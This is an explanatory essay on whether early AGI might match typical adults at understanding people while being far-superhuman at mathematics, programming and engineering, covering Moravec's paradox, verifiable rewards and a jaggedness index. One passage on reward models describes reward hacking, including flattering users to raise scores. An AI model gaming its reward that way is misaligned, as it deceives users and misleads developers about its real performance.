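# Uneven capability profiles in early AGI: human-level social understanding beside far-superhuman ability elsewhere

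## What a capability profile is, and which profile is in question

A capability profile records one system's level of ability in each of several domains, such as mathematics, programming and understanding people. Psychologists have long drawn up such profiles for schoolchildren and job applicants, and AI researchers now do the same for AI systems. The profiles are relevant to the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed name for an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. This definition allows for very uneven ability, although the name suggests an even spread. An early AGI might understand people about as well as an ordinary adult does and yet be far-superhuman, meaning well beyond the best human expert, in mathematics, programming or engineering.

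A system's score on a task means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) name two obvious candidates for the group, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. They also describe a capability floor, the level a system reaches in all the domains considered, above which its strengths stand out as spikes. A system that is brilliant at mathematics but has hardly any memory has a low floor, and they doubt that it would change much in the world.

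Jaggedness, the usual word for the odd shape of AI ability, is the degree to which a system's strengths and weaknesses differ in pattern from those of people. It means more than unevenness, because people are uneven too. Nearly anyone can draw a box around each cat in a photograph, but almost no one can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head (Erdil 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*). A system that was good at the first task and bad at the second, in the same proportions as people, would count as smooth. So would a system that beat people by the same margin at everything, because Morris and colleagues measure each ability against the range of human performance and then look at how much the results vary. A system can therefore be jagged without being bad at anything, for example if it has ordinary social skill and extraordinary mathematical ability.

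### Two stages of training

Most of the systems under discussion are built on large language models, which are neural networks: programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic, with adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text (web pages, books, transcripts of videos) with the next word hidden. The network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and a separate program then adjusts the weights so that the actual next word would have scored higher. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he..., where "deserved" and "expected" should be likely and "grapes" unlikely. Predicting this correctly seems to require some understanding of grading, fairness and what students hope for. This is one reason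 to think that pretraining produces a human model, meaning a representation inside the system of how people think, value or behave. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that networks trained this way learn about people's hopes and motivations. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning had argued in 2022 that training on language alone would never come near human intelligence.

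Later stages of training turn this text predictor into something that can hold a conversation or finish a job. In one of them, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more probable. The program might run the model's code against a set of tests, or compare its final number with the known answer. Because no person has to check the work, the model can make vast numbers of attempts. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, suggests that this kind of feedback made AI good at chess, and that legal reasoning may lag because nothing can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. Tact has no automatic grader either. To teach manners and helpfulness, developers have relied heavily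 on paid workers to pick the best of several replies, and have trained the model on those choices. Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that verifiable rewards make profiles more jagged, but they do not measure the effect.

### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged AGI"

Researchers noticed long before language models that different tasks are hard for machines than for people. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that the tasks people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning, were the hardest to automate. His book *Mind Children* (1988) contains the best-known version of this observation, now called Moravec's paradox. Computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, but giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained difficult or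 impossible. He attributed this to evolution, since the senses and movement had evolved over a very long time and abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000 years.

A decade later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and "social interaction" as the peaks. Growing computer power floods the land from the bottom up. In this picture, machines master theorem proving well before they master dealing with people, which is the order that an uneven early AGI would require. Moravec expected the water to cover the peaks as well within another half century.

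How much weight can the map bear? Not a great deal, I think most readers of the later criticism would have to say.

 

Moravec based his paradox on intuition and hardware trends, and Narayanan complains in AI as Normal Technology that nobody has ever tested it. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. With those tasks left out, human difficulty and machine difficulty are bound to look like opposites. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed it around 2012. Erdil makes the weaker and safer claim that a task's difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI. That is a reason to expect some unevenness, but not to expect the weak spot to be social.

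The word "jagged" entered the discussion through a field experiment. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with access completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. On another assignment, a business case beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that 84.5% of consultants were correct without AI, 70.6% with it, and 60% with both AI and an introduction to writing prompts. The model had handled the spreadsheet figures properly but missed a clue buried in interview notes. A single case with a 2023 model is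 too little evidence to conclude that it was good at arithmetic but poor at understanding people.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a fine-grained unevenness, in which a model does one task well and another badly even though both look equally hard to a professional. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the study, applied the word "jagged" to whole systems in April 2025. He called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough elsewhere that it takes human expertise to find out where (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Google DeepMind paper of January 2026 then tied the word to a human baseline and proposed ways to measure jaggedness. The older, finer sense still applies, because a high level in a whole domain can hide failures inside it. According to The Yale Review, one skill often predicts similar skills in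 people but does not in AI.

### Three parts of social understanding

Social understanding covers reading what people think and feel, predicting what they will do, and influencing them. Suppose a manager has to tell an employee that someone else got the promotion. She may notice that his cheerfulness is forced, predict that he will start looking for another job by spring, and find the words or the offer that persuade him to stay.

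Reading minds includes what psychologists call theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, wants and knowledge to others and seeing that these may differ from one's own. The manager uses it when she remembers that the employee does not yet know who got the job. Prediction is possible without most of this ability. An insurer can forecast the claims of thousands of drivers without knowing what any of them feels. Influence is possible without either mind reading or prediction, since an advertiser can try a hundred slogans and keep whichever sells, without knowing why it works.

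Prediction also makes it less clear what "human-level" could mean. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing text as its human author would have. The forum post *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* argues that a large enough model could therefore be "very superhuman" at simulating quite average people. The simulated characters would be no cleverer than the people they were based on, but the model would simulate them more accurately than any person could. Such a model might seem to have ordinary social ability in conversation while being extraordinarily good at forecasting behaviour. The post bases this argument on how the models work and doesn't test it against human forecasters.

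A system can beat a person without understanding them. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, claimed to see into his opponents' minds during play. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. According to Moravec, its builders said it relied on a database of openings and endgames, tuned scoring and raw speed. A system far ahead in some technical field might likewise get its way against people without understanding them at all.

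### Which humans?

The meaning of "human-level" depends on the comparison group. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes ranking AI systems by levels. It sets "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The percentiles are calculated only among people who have the skill, so a test of written English compares the system with adults who are literate and fluent.

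This rule works differently in the two halves of the profile. Few adults can program, so the median programmer is far above the median adult. But almost every adult can tell when a friend is upset, so the median skilled reader of people is roughly the median adult. A system at the 50th percentile on both scales would therefore seem to the public like a the specialist in programming but ordinary in conversation. Some of the apparent unevenness would then come from the choice of comparison group. Even the worked example in the Google DeepMind paper mixes its groups, using experts as the baseline for mathematics and ordinary people for visual puzzles.

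At least three human comparisons make sense for social understanding: the typical adult, people whose jobs centre on dealing with others (such as negotiators, therapists and interviewers), and the best of those professionals in the world. A system could easily surpass the typical adult and still fall well short of an experienced hostage negotiator. A headline that AI "beats humans" at empathy or persuasion is hard to interpret without knowing which humans took part and how hard they were trying.

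### The hypothesis and its two rivals

The hypothesis is that the first systems to match a typical adult across most cognitive tasks will read, predict and influence people at a level between the typical adult and the competent professional, while being far-superhuman in mathematics, programming or engineering. The 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues allows for this combination, since a "Competent" AGI may be superhuman at a subset of tasks. They add that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety, for example if it acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning.

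One rival view is that social ability becomes superhuman along with other abilities. The argument from simulation supports this view, at least for prediction. A broader argument is that a sufficiently advanced AGI could remove its relative weaknesses by directing its own learning at them. Morris and colleagues mention this possibility in their 2026 paper, although they expect jaggedness to last. If they are wrong, the uneven profile could still describe an early period, and its length would matter a good deal. Systems that outdo the best professionals in all three parts of social understanding, under fair conditions, would be evidence for this view.

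In the other rival profile, social ability stays below human level while technical ability moves far ahead. Moravec's landscape comes closest to this profile, as long as AI has not reached the abilities at its peaks. Such a system could count as AGI under the 2023 framework, which requires a given level on *most* tasks, even if its social deficit were serious. It would fall short under a definition that requires that level in *all* domains.

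The technical half of the hypothesis is also open to doubt. Narayanan regards superhuman AI reasoning as a myth, and thinks success in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, is a poor guide to success in open ones, such as law or scientific research. His objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check much of the work. It is stronger in engineering, where people may not know whether a design is good until they see how it works with real weather, suppliers and users.

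The three parts of social understanding also need not improve together. A system might persuade better than any salesman and still misjudge what the customer already knows. The hypothesis and both rivals treat social understanding as one quantity, so such a split would count against all of them.

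## Arguments for why an AI system's profile would differ from the human one

People get their abilities from evolution and about two decades of childhood and schooling. A language model gets its abilities from text, automatic scoring, and whatever its developer chooses to pay for. Two such different processes are unlikely to produce the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Four more specific arguments support the prediction that social understanding will trail mathematics, programming and engineering. They concern evolution, the limits of text, the ease of checking answers, and money.

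For the hypothesis to hold, social ability must be near the human level, not just behind the system's other abilities. A system could be a hundred times better than people at mathematics and only twice as good at understanding them, and its social ability would trail but still be superhuman. Of the four arguments, only the one about text gives a reason for social ability to settle near the human level.

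### People as specialists in people

The premises of the evolutionary argument are that natural selection acted on our ancestors' social skills for millions of years but hardly at all on their mathematics, and that long selection makes a skill efficient. If both are true, a machine needs far more ability to match an ordinary person at social skills than at algebra. A machine that improved evenly on some neutral scale would therefore overtake people at algebra first.

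Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, illustrated how weak people are at arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand and reached a record 707 digits in 1873, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec put the average computer of his day a million times ahead of people in arithmetic, about level in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times behind in perception, movement and common sense. He thought people had never noticed how badly they reason because they had no competition before computers.

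In *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Knight Lee (2024) extends this argument to engineering. Our ancestors had no use for adding large numbers, and Lee thinks they had little use for inventiveness either, because one person could invent a better spear and everyone else could copy it. People may therefore be very inefficient engineers without knowing it, since all the other animals are worse. Lee guesses that we are not quite as bad at engineering as at mental arithmetic.

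Sight and movement are old skills in most animals, so Moravec's estimates don't settle whether social skill belongs with them. An experiment with apes and toddlers suggests that it does. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, still years away from school. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, the subject had to copy a demonstrated solution, find a reward from someone's pointing, follow a person's gaze or work out what an adult was trying and failing to do. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by a similar margin on the physical and social tasks.

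| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Quantities only | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, though chimpanzees were far better at using a stick (74% against 23%). On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. Excluding one skill, copying a demonstrated solution, shrinks the children's lead over the chimpanzees from 38 points to about 20, which is still large. The "theory of mind" tasks also tested only simple judgments about gaze and intention, which are much easier than guessing why a colleague has gone quiet.

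*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) rejects this whole style of comparison. It lists this experiment among nine in which the apes and the children differed in testing environment, relevant experience, recruitment and procedure, and nearly always in age. The apes were caged and aged 3 to 21, while the children had spent their lives with people who point at things. In an older study of pointing, Leavens separated out the scores of the two apes that had grown up among people and found that they did about as well as the children. Two apes are not many, but the objection is serious because each of these differences could explain the result instead. Herrmann and colleagues cite domestic dogs, which do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, but pet dogs also live with people who point at things.

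This dispute matters less for AI than it might seem, because an adult's social skill is hard to match whether it came from genes or from practice. The origin does affect AI's prospects, though, because if children learn the skill through years of company, a machine might also learn it from enough data. A more basic problem is that comparisons with apes can't show how close people come to the best possible social performance. Lee's remark about engineering applies here too. We might be poor at reading each other and never have noticed, because every other animal is worse.

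### What text leaves out

Text is a good sample of mathematics but a patchy sample of people. A written proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it, whereas a letter ending a relationship omits the sentence the writer deleted and usually what the recipient did next. People also keep many of their motives hidden for years, while a model in pretraining mostly sees disconnected fragments. If a system trained to imitate people also can't rise much above them, its social ability should climb towards the level of the people who wrote the text and then stall.

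The premise about imitation is false as a general rule. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* already gave one exception, a model that predicts average people better than any person could. *Transcendence* (2024) demonstrates another in chess. The experimenters trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next move in public records of human games, excluding games by players above a chosen rating. Some of the models played better than anyone in their training data.

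The effect comes from how the program picks a move. The model gives each possible move i a probability p_i, and the program samples at temperature T, choosing each move with a probability proportional to p_i^(1/T). At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as the model predicts a person would. The lower the temperature, the more often it plays the most likely move.

Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% are split evenly among six different blunders. A program that imitates these players faithfully plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it does so about 73% of the time, and close to zero it nearly always does. Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, which is the best one here because the blunders are split. If the 60% all fall for the same tempting mistake, lowering the temperature makes the program more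 likely to repeat it, and close to zero it nearly always does.

The chess results fit this account. The models surpassed the best player in their training data only at low sampling temperatures, and models trained on less varied games failed to do so. A model that imitates people can outperform them this way only when their mistakes differ. Voting also can't produce a good move that none of the players considers, so it is unlikely to lead to far-superhuman ability.

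People make both individual and shared mistakes about each other. One person misjudges a friend's mood because she is tired and another because he is distracted, and averaging many people's judgments would reduce such errors. But if nearly everyone mistakes confidence for competence, averaging preserves the error. The prediction depends heavily on how many social errors are of each kind, and I don't know of a good estimate.

 

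Text also contains more of private life than the argument implies. Diaries, anonymous confessions and court records contain things that people don't say to each other in person, and many of them report how matters turned out. *The shape of AGI*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, points out that language models train on and retain far more than any human sees. A model can train on more accounts of divorce than a marriage counsellor could ever read. The argument is strongest for information that is rarely written down, such as a pause before an answer or the later course of a conversation that nobody wrote about.

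### What a program can check

Post-training shifts the balance further towards technical subjects. The blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how easily people can verify the answer. There is no scale for verifiability, so the proportionality is not literal, but verifiable rewards provide a mechanism for the claim.

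One common way of training on such rewards compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model writes eight versions of a program and two pass the tests. Passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, so the average is 0.25. The training algorithm then makes the two successes more probable, because they scored above the average, and the six failures less probable. This can take seconds, and a given program gets the same test result every time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward needn't be perfect, as long as pursuing it improves performance on the real task. Even in mathematics the reward can be wrong, for instance when a model writes the right answer in an unexpected format.

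Suppose a model is learning to negotiate, and a certain opening remark raises the chance of a deal from 50% to 52%. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, detecting that difference reliably takes about 10,000 negotiations with the remark and another 10,000 without it. Each negotiation needs a real counterpart and takes perhaps a week. At the end, the developer knows how many deals went through, but not whether the other side felt cheated and will never come back.

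Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by September 2026 two systems, Harmonic's Aristotle and Google DeepMind's Aletheia, had resolved 13 of about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had made progress on 23 of 67 problems. These results fit the argument but don't prove it, since mathematics also has a rich written record and heavy investment.

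Small improvements in reliability can have large effects on long problems, which may explain why training on checkable answers improves models so much. If a proof has ten steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) tested a version of this idea by training models only on isolated elementary steps, then giving them unfamiliar problems that combined those steps. It concludes that such training may unlock new abilities without adding new knowledge, because chains of reasoning that used to fail start to succeed. Performance on some problems fell while the average rose, so this kind of training can make a profile more uneven even within the subject it targets.

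#### The engineer and the strategist

Knight Lee's post applies the argument to long-term judgement, suggesting that the first AGI might be very good at engineering but bad at wisdom and strategy. AI developers don't understand the networks they train, so they can produce an ability only if they can evaluate the result. To evaluate wisdom, they would have to let an agent make a decision, then wait years to see whether it advanced the agent's goals. Natural selection tested our ancestors this way for hundreds of thousands of years, and AI companies don't have that much time. Lee weakens the argument considerably by adding that the system's decisions could still be superhuman, simply because it thinks longer about possible regrets and has less ego to protect.

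Much of strategy consists of predicting what people and institutions will do over years, and the argument applies at least to that part. Strategy also involves choosing goals, and a negotiator who understands the other side perfectly may still pursue a foolish goal.

Seth Herd, replying under the post, accepted that evolution gave people an intuitive sense of danger that a trained system might lack, but he disagreed with most of the rest. He argued that people become wise mainly through stories of other people's successes and failures, rather than by making decisions and waiting years for the results, and that an AGI can read those stories faster than anyone. He also said that most engineering involves materials, chemistry and creative thought rather than mathematics, and he judged people and early AGI roughly equal at it. He expected AI to eventually pull ahead in every domain, and to do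 so fairly quickly.

Lee conceded the point about stories but added that people pass on the surprising ones and the ones that confirm their beliefs, and leave out details that don't fit. Lee guessed that someone who wasn't very wise could study such stories for decades and end up one standard deviation wiser. This is the best part of Lee's case, because most storytellers share this distortion, so a vote among them would not remove it. Lee's fallback argument is that engineering and wisdom are unlikely to pass the human level at exactly the same moment. That is almost certainly true, but the argument is weaker because it doesn't establish which comes first. Lee also agreed with Herd that the AI of the time was no good at engineering, and thought it good only at things like memorization and repetitive tasks. The mathematical results of 2026 have made that remark out of date.

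#### Can developers do without a checker?

When there is no checker, another model can do the grading. *CAPE* (2025) describes work by Su and colleagues in which different models largely agreed when judging answers in medicine, chemistry, economics and education, provided an expert had already written a reference answer to compare against. It is hard to write a reference answer to a question like "Why did my sister stop calling?", because only the sister could supply it, and she may not know either. Without a reference answer, developers can train a reward model to score replies, but *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) warns that this is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task. An obvious way to do this in conversation is to flatter the user.

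*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports results that are harder to reconcile with the argument. The study trained a base model further in several ways, some with checkable answers and some with a reward model scoring its replies. Training on open-ended chat raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by 23.8 points, and training on mathematics with checkable answers raised it by 24.4. Across all the versions, the share of answers with faulty reasoning on a standard mathematics test fell from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6%. If the choice of training subject matters this little, there is less reason to expect automatic grading to improve the subjects it can grade more than others.

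But these gains transferred from chat to mathematics and programming. For social ability to benefit, they would have to transfer the other way, from mathematics to judgement about people. The starting model was also weak by current standards, solving only 58.5% of the programming problems before the extra training. On the hardest competition mathematics, training on mathematics kept a small advantage. Far-superhuman ability would have to appear on hard problems like those, so a small advantage there may count for more than a tie on the easy ones.

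Supporters of the checking argument tend to overlook that it applies unevenly to the three parts of social understanding. Some kinds of influence are easy to score, because a computer can record within seconds whether someone clicked, bought or donated. Predictions can be checked too, even if the outcomes arrive late. But it may never be possible to check what a person privately felt. The argument therefore implies a system that gets very good at quick persuasion while its reading of minds lags, which differs from the profile in the hypothesis.

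### Where the money goes

Developers also choose which abilities to improve. In his 1998 essay, Moravec saw no sense in using one of the most powerful computers, which cost tens of millions of dollars, to build an "ersatz-human" when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He expected such machines to be used for physical and mathematical problems that nothing else could solve. The modern version of the argument is that companies pay for abilities that bring quick returns, and that programming ability brings them sooner than tact. AI companies also write a lot of software themselves, so they benefit from a system's programming ability before they sell anything.

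Commercial incentives can make a capability profile more uneven, as the history of computer chess shows. Moravec recounts that from 1960 to 1990 most AI researchers worked on machines that ran about a million instructions per second. Chess researchers had more computing power because computer companies donated time on their best machines, since a strong chess program was free advertising. By 1997 Deep Blue was examining 200 million positions a second, which Moravec equated to three trillion instructions per second on a general-purpose computer. This difference in hardware is part of the reason computers looked so much better at chess than at common sense.

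Moravec's essay also contains the best reply to his point about cost, which is that animals learn individually, but a company can train one machine and copy what it has learned into any number of others. The expense of building an artificial human is then spread over every customer, and cheap human labour is no longer much of a deterrent. Companies can also make plenty of money from social skill, in sales, advertising, customer service and companionship. The investment argument explains a profile after the fact better than it predicts one, because it depends on what a few companies decide to sell next.

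Customers might help preserve the gap. *The shape of AGI* predicts that firms will reorganise their work around whatever AI does well and leave the rest to people. In translation, for example, a computer often writes the first draft and a person checks it for errors. Firms that divide work this way have less reason to pay for AI that can do the rest. The essay also argues that AI is unlikely to soon take over jobs such as police officer or political leader, because the public cares more about the values of the people who hold them than about their intelligence. This would limit demand even for a system with superb social skills.

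### The case for abilities rising together

Developers may find ways for AI systems to practise social skills as easily as they practise chess, for example by simulating the people they would talk to. *UserLM-R1* (2026) describes a language model that plays the user in a conversation. Its developers give it a personal profile and a goal, have it reason before each reply, and then use reinforcement learning to improve its strategy. Another model could bargain with thousands of these simulated users overnight. However, it would learn how to succeed with the simulation, and a simulated customer may give in to arguments that would make a real one walk out. Chess practice doesn't have this problem because the rules are the same in a tournament.

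Real people can also supply feedback. More than a billion people now use AI systems, and their chats contain far more social reactions than any person meets in a lifetime, including thanks, complaints and rephrased questions. But most of these reactions are immediate. A man who gets bad advice about his brother may thank the model warmly, weeks before the advice leads to a quarrel. Such feedback seems much better suited to training a pleasant manner and short-term influence than to training foresight.

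Profiles have also changed quickly. According to a comment under *The shape of AGI*, versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 scored below 7% in 2021 on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Researchers estimated that reaching 40% without better algorithms would take a model with 10^35 parameters. Two years later GPT-4 scored 73%, using step-by-step reasoning, self-checking and a tool for running code. Anyone who took the 2021 profile as permanent would have predicted a machine fluent in human conversation and hopeless at mathematics, which is the reverse of the hypothesis. Today's weak spots are therefore a poor guide to those of an early AGI. However, a program can check the answers to MATH problems, so this rapid improvement is also what one would expect from the checking argument.

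A deeper objection is that the abilities can't be separated at all. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a LessWrong essay, treats engineering nanotechnology and deceiving as in some sense "the same" capability, and compares an AGI that can do the first but not the second to one that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The essay associates this outlook with the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, without claiming to speak for them, and says that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, and the staff of the major AI companies don't share it.

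This argument treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. The essay compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program another computer can run, given enough time and memory. A machine that narrowly misses Turing-completeness is far less capable than one that has it. General intelligence, on this account, is the ability to build a working model of anything, from particles to markets to other minds, and use it to pursue a goal. Engineering a device and deceiving a person would then be two uses of one ability. Herrmann and colleagues offer some support for this view. They allow that the distinctive human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's mental states, and that it may have evolved for dealing with minds and only later spread to the physical world.

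The analogy doesn't establish inseparability, because Turing-completeness describes what a machine can do in principle, not how well or how fast. The essay's own example of general intelligence is people, who take years to learn engineering and may never become good at lying. A general system might be able to learn deception without having learned it, just as a brilliant engineer may be able to learn Portuguese but not speak a word of it. What the system can do at a given time depends on its data and practice, which the arguments about text and checking address. The claim of inseparability is most convincing as a warning that a system may later acquire a skill it lacks.

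The essay also allows for an uneven period. When general intelligence first forms in an AI system, it may have little computing power, and older, specialised habits may override it most of the time. Such a system could be an AGI and still have a very lopsided profile. The author expects this stage to be easy to miss and possibly very short, perhaps a few steps of a single training run, because developers would give the first general system far more computing power than it needed. That expectation assumes that existing language models have no general intelligence and work entirely from ready-made solutions, which is harder to believe now that systems built on them have begun solving open problems in mathematics.

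## Benchmark studies that profile AI systems against people

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores with every new model, but raw scores mean little without a human baseline. A system's scores in mathematics, programming and social understanding must be put on a common scale before anyone can check whether they have the shape that the arguments predict. The obvious candidate for that scale is the spread of scores among people.

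### Scoring a system in human units

In their January 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues convert each benchmark score into a z-score. They take the model's score, subtract the average human score, and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people differ:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z-score of 0 is the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, a system at +1 outscores about 84% of people and one at +2 outscores about 98%.

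Some tasks would wreck this scale. A computer multiplying ten-digit numbers might be thousands of standard deviations ahead of people, and that one result would swamp everything else in the profile. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores at a limit C, for example 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. They admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile (the 99th is at 2.3 and the 99.9th at 3.1). The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks:

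J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here zᵢ is the clipped score on task i and z̄ is the average clipped score. J is 0 if the system leads or trails people by the same margin on every task. It reaches its maximum, C, if half the scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower limit.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. The AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid.

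| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. J falls from 1.50 for the older model to 0.91 for the newer one, while the average z-score rises from 0.49 to 1.38. Morris and colleagues interpret this as the profile becoming smoother, because the model improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

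Results from two tasks are weak evidence, and Morris and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. The fall in J can also be explained by the AIME's maximum score. A perfect paper has a z-score of 2.50 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99, so the next model could gain at most 0.51, however good it was at mathematics. On the puzzles, it could gain 2.59. A system with perfect scores on both tests would have a J of 0.47, even if its mathematical ability far exceeded its puzzle-solving ability.

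The choice of human baseline is also a problem. Morris and colleagues treat the AIME contestants as experts, but they are talented teenagers, so outscoring nearly all of them does not show that a system is better than professional mathematicians, let alone the best of them.

### An example with five tasks

To see how the index would treat the profile in the hypothesis, suppose someone tests a system on social understanding, mathematics, programming, engineering and physics. It is exactly average at the social task (z = 0) and so far ahead at the other four that their scores are all clipped to the limit of 3. The average clipped score is 12/5 = 2.4. The social score is 2.4 below this average and each of the others is 0.6 above it, so the squared differences add up to 5.76 + 4 × 0.36 = 7.2. Dividing by 5 gives 1.44, and the square root is 1.2.

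A system with the reverse profile, a social genius that is average at the four technical subjects, has an average clipped score of 0.6, with one score 2.4 above it and four scores 0.6 below it. The squared differences are the same as before, so J is again 1.2. The table shows more profiles.

| Invented profile | Social z | Each technical z | J, clipped at 3 | J, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average socially, well ahead elsewhere | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
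| Average socially, immensely ahead elsewhere | 0 | 30 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Immensely ahead socially, average elsewhere | 30 | 0 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Below average socially, immensely ahead elsewhere | −1 | 30 | 1.6 | 12.4 |
| Well ahead socially, immensely ahead elsewhere | 3 | 30 | 0 | 10.8 |

A J of 1.2 therefore does not show which ability lags or how far the others lead. Under a bell curve, about one person in 740 scores above 3, so the clipped scale stops at the level of a very good human. The system in the last row is 27 standard deviations further ahead in mathematics than in social understanding, yet it gets the same index value as a perfectly smooth profile. Clipping hides the information needed by someone worried about one extreme ability in an otherwise ordinary system.

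Removing the limit on scores would help only if the higher scores could be interpreted. Nobody has ever scored 30 standard deviations above the human average on a programming test, so there is no human example of what such a score means. The test would also need questions hard enough to distinguish a system at 10 standard deviations from one at 30, and people would get nearly all of those questions wrong.

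J also depends on the list of tasks. Morris and colleagues think roughly ten to twenty categories make a manageable profile. If only one of twenty is social and the other nineteen are at the limit, J drops from 1.2 to 0.65, although the system is just as lopsided as before. They describe three ways of drawing up the list: by cognitive abilities such as memory, by practical skills such as coding or social and emotional skill, or by the work people actually use a model for. Each has a different share of social items, so the same system could come out smooth on one list and jagged on another. They acknowledge that a single number loses detail and recommend using the index alongside the full profile, which is what the hypothesis about early AGI describes.

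### Mathematics, puzzles and programming in 2026

In figures that Morris and colleagues compiled in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored near the top on the AIME and ahead of about two thirds of people on ARC-AGI-1. The previous model generation scored a full standard deviation below the human average on the same puzzles. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) still cites the ARC-AGI series as a place where people quickly work out unfamiliar rules and models struggle, but that description was out of date for the original puzzles by January. A harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, was created because ARC-AGI-1 had little room left to measure improvement, since a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 has a z-score of just 1.57.

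The better evidence of far-superhuman mathematical ability now comes from research problems, such as the Erdős problems that AI systems had resolved by September 2026. These results are hard to score against people. If no person has solved a problem, the mean and standard deviation of human scores are both 0, so calculating a z-score would require dividing by zero. The clipped scale would record a solution as a 3, the same as a very good contest performance. Solving a few open problems also doesn't show that a system is well beyond the best mathematicians in general, since it may have failed at hundreds of others.

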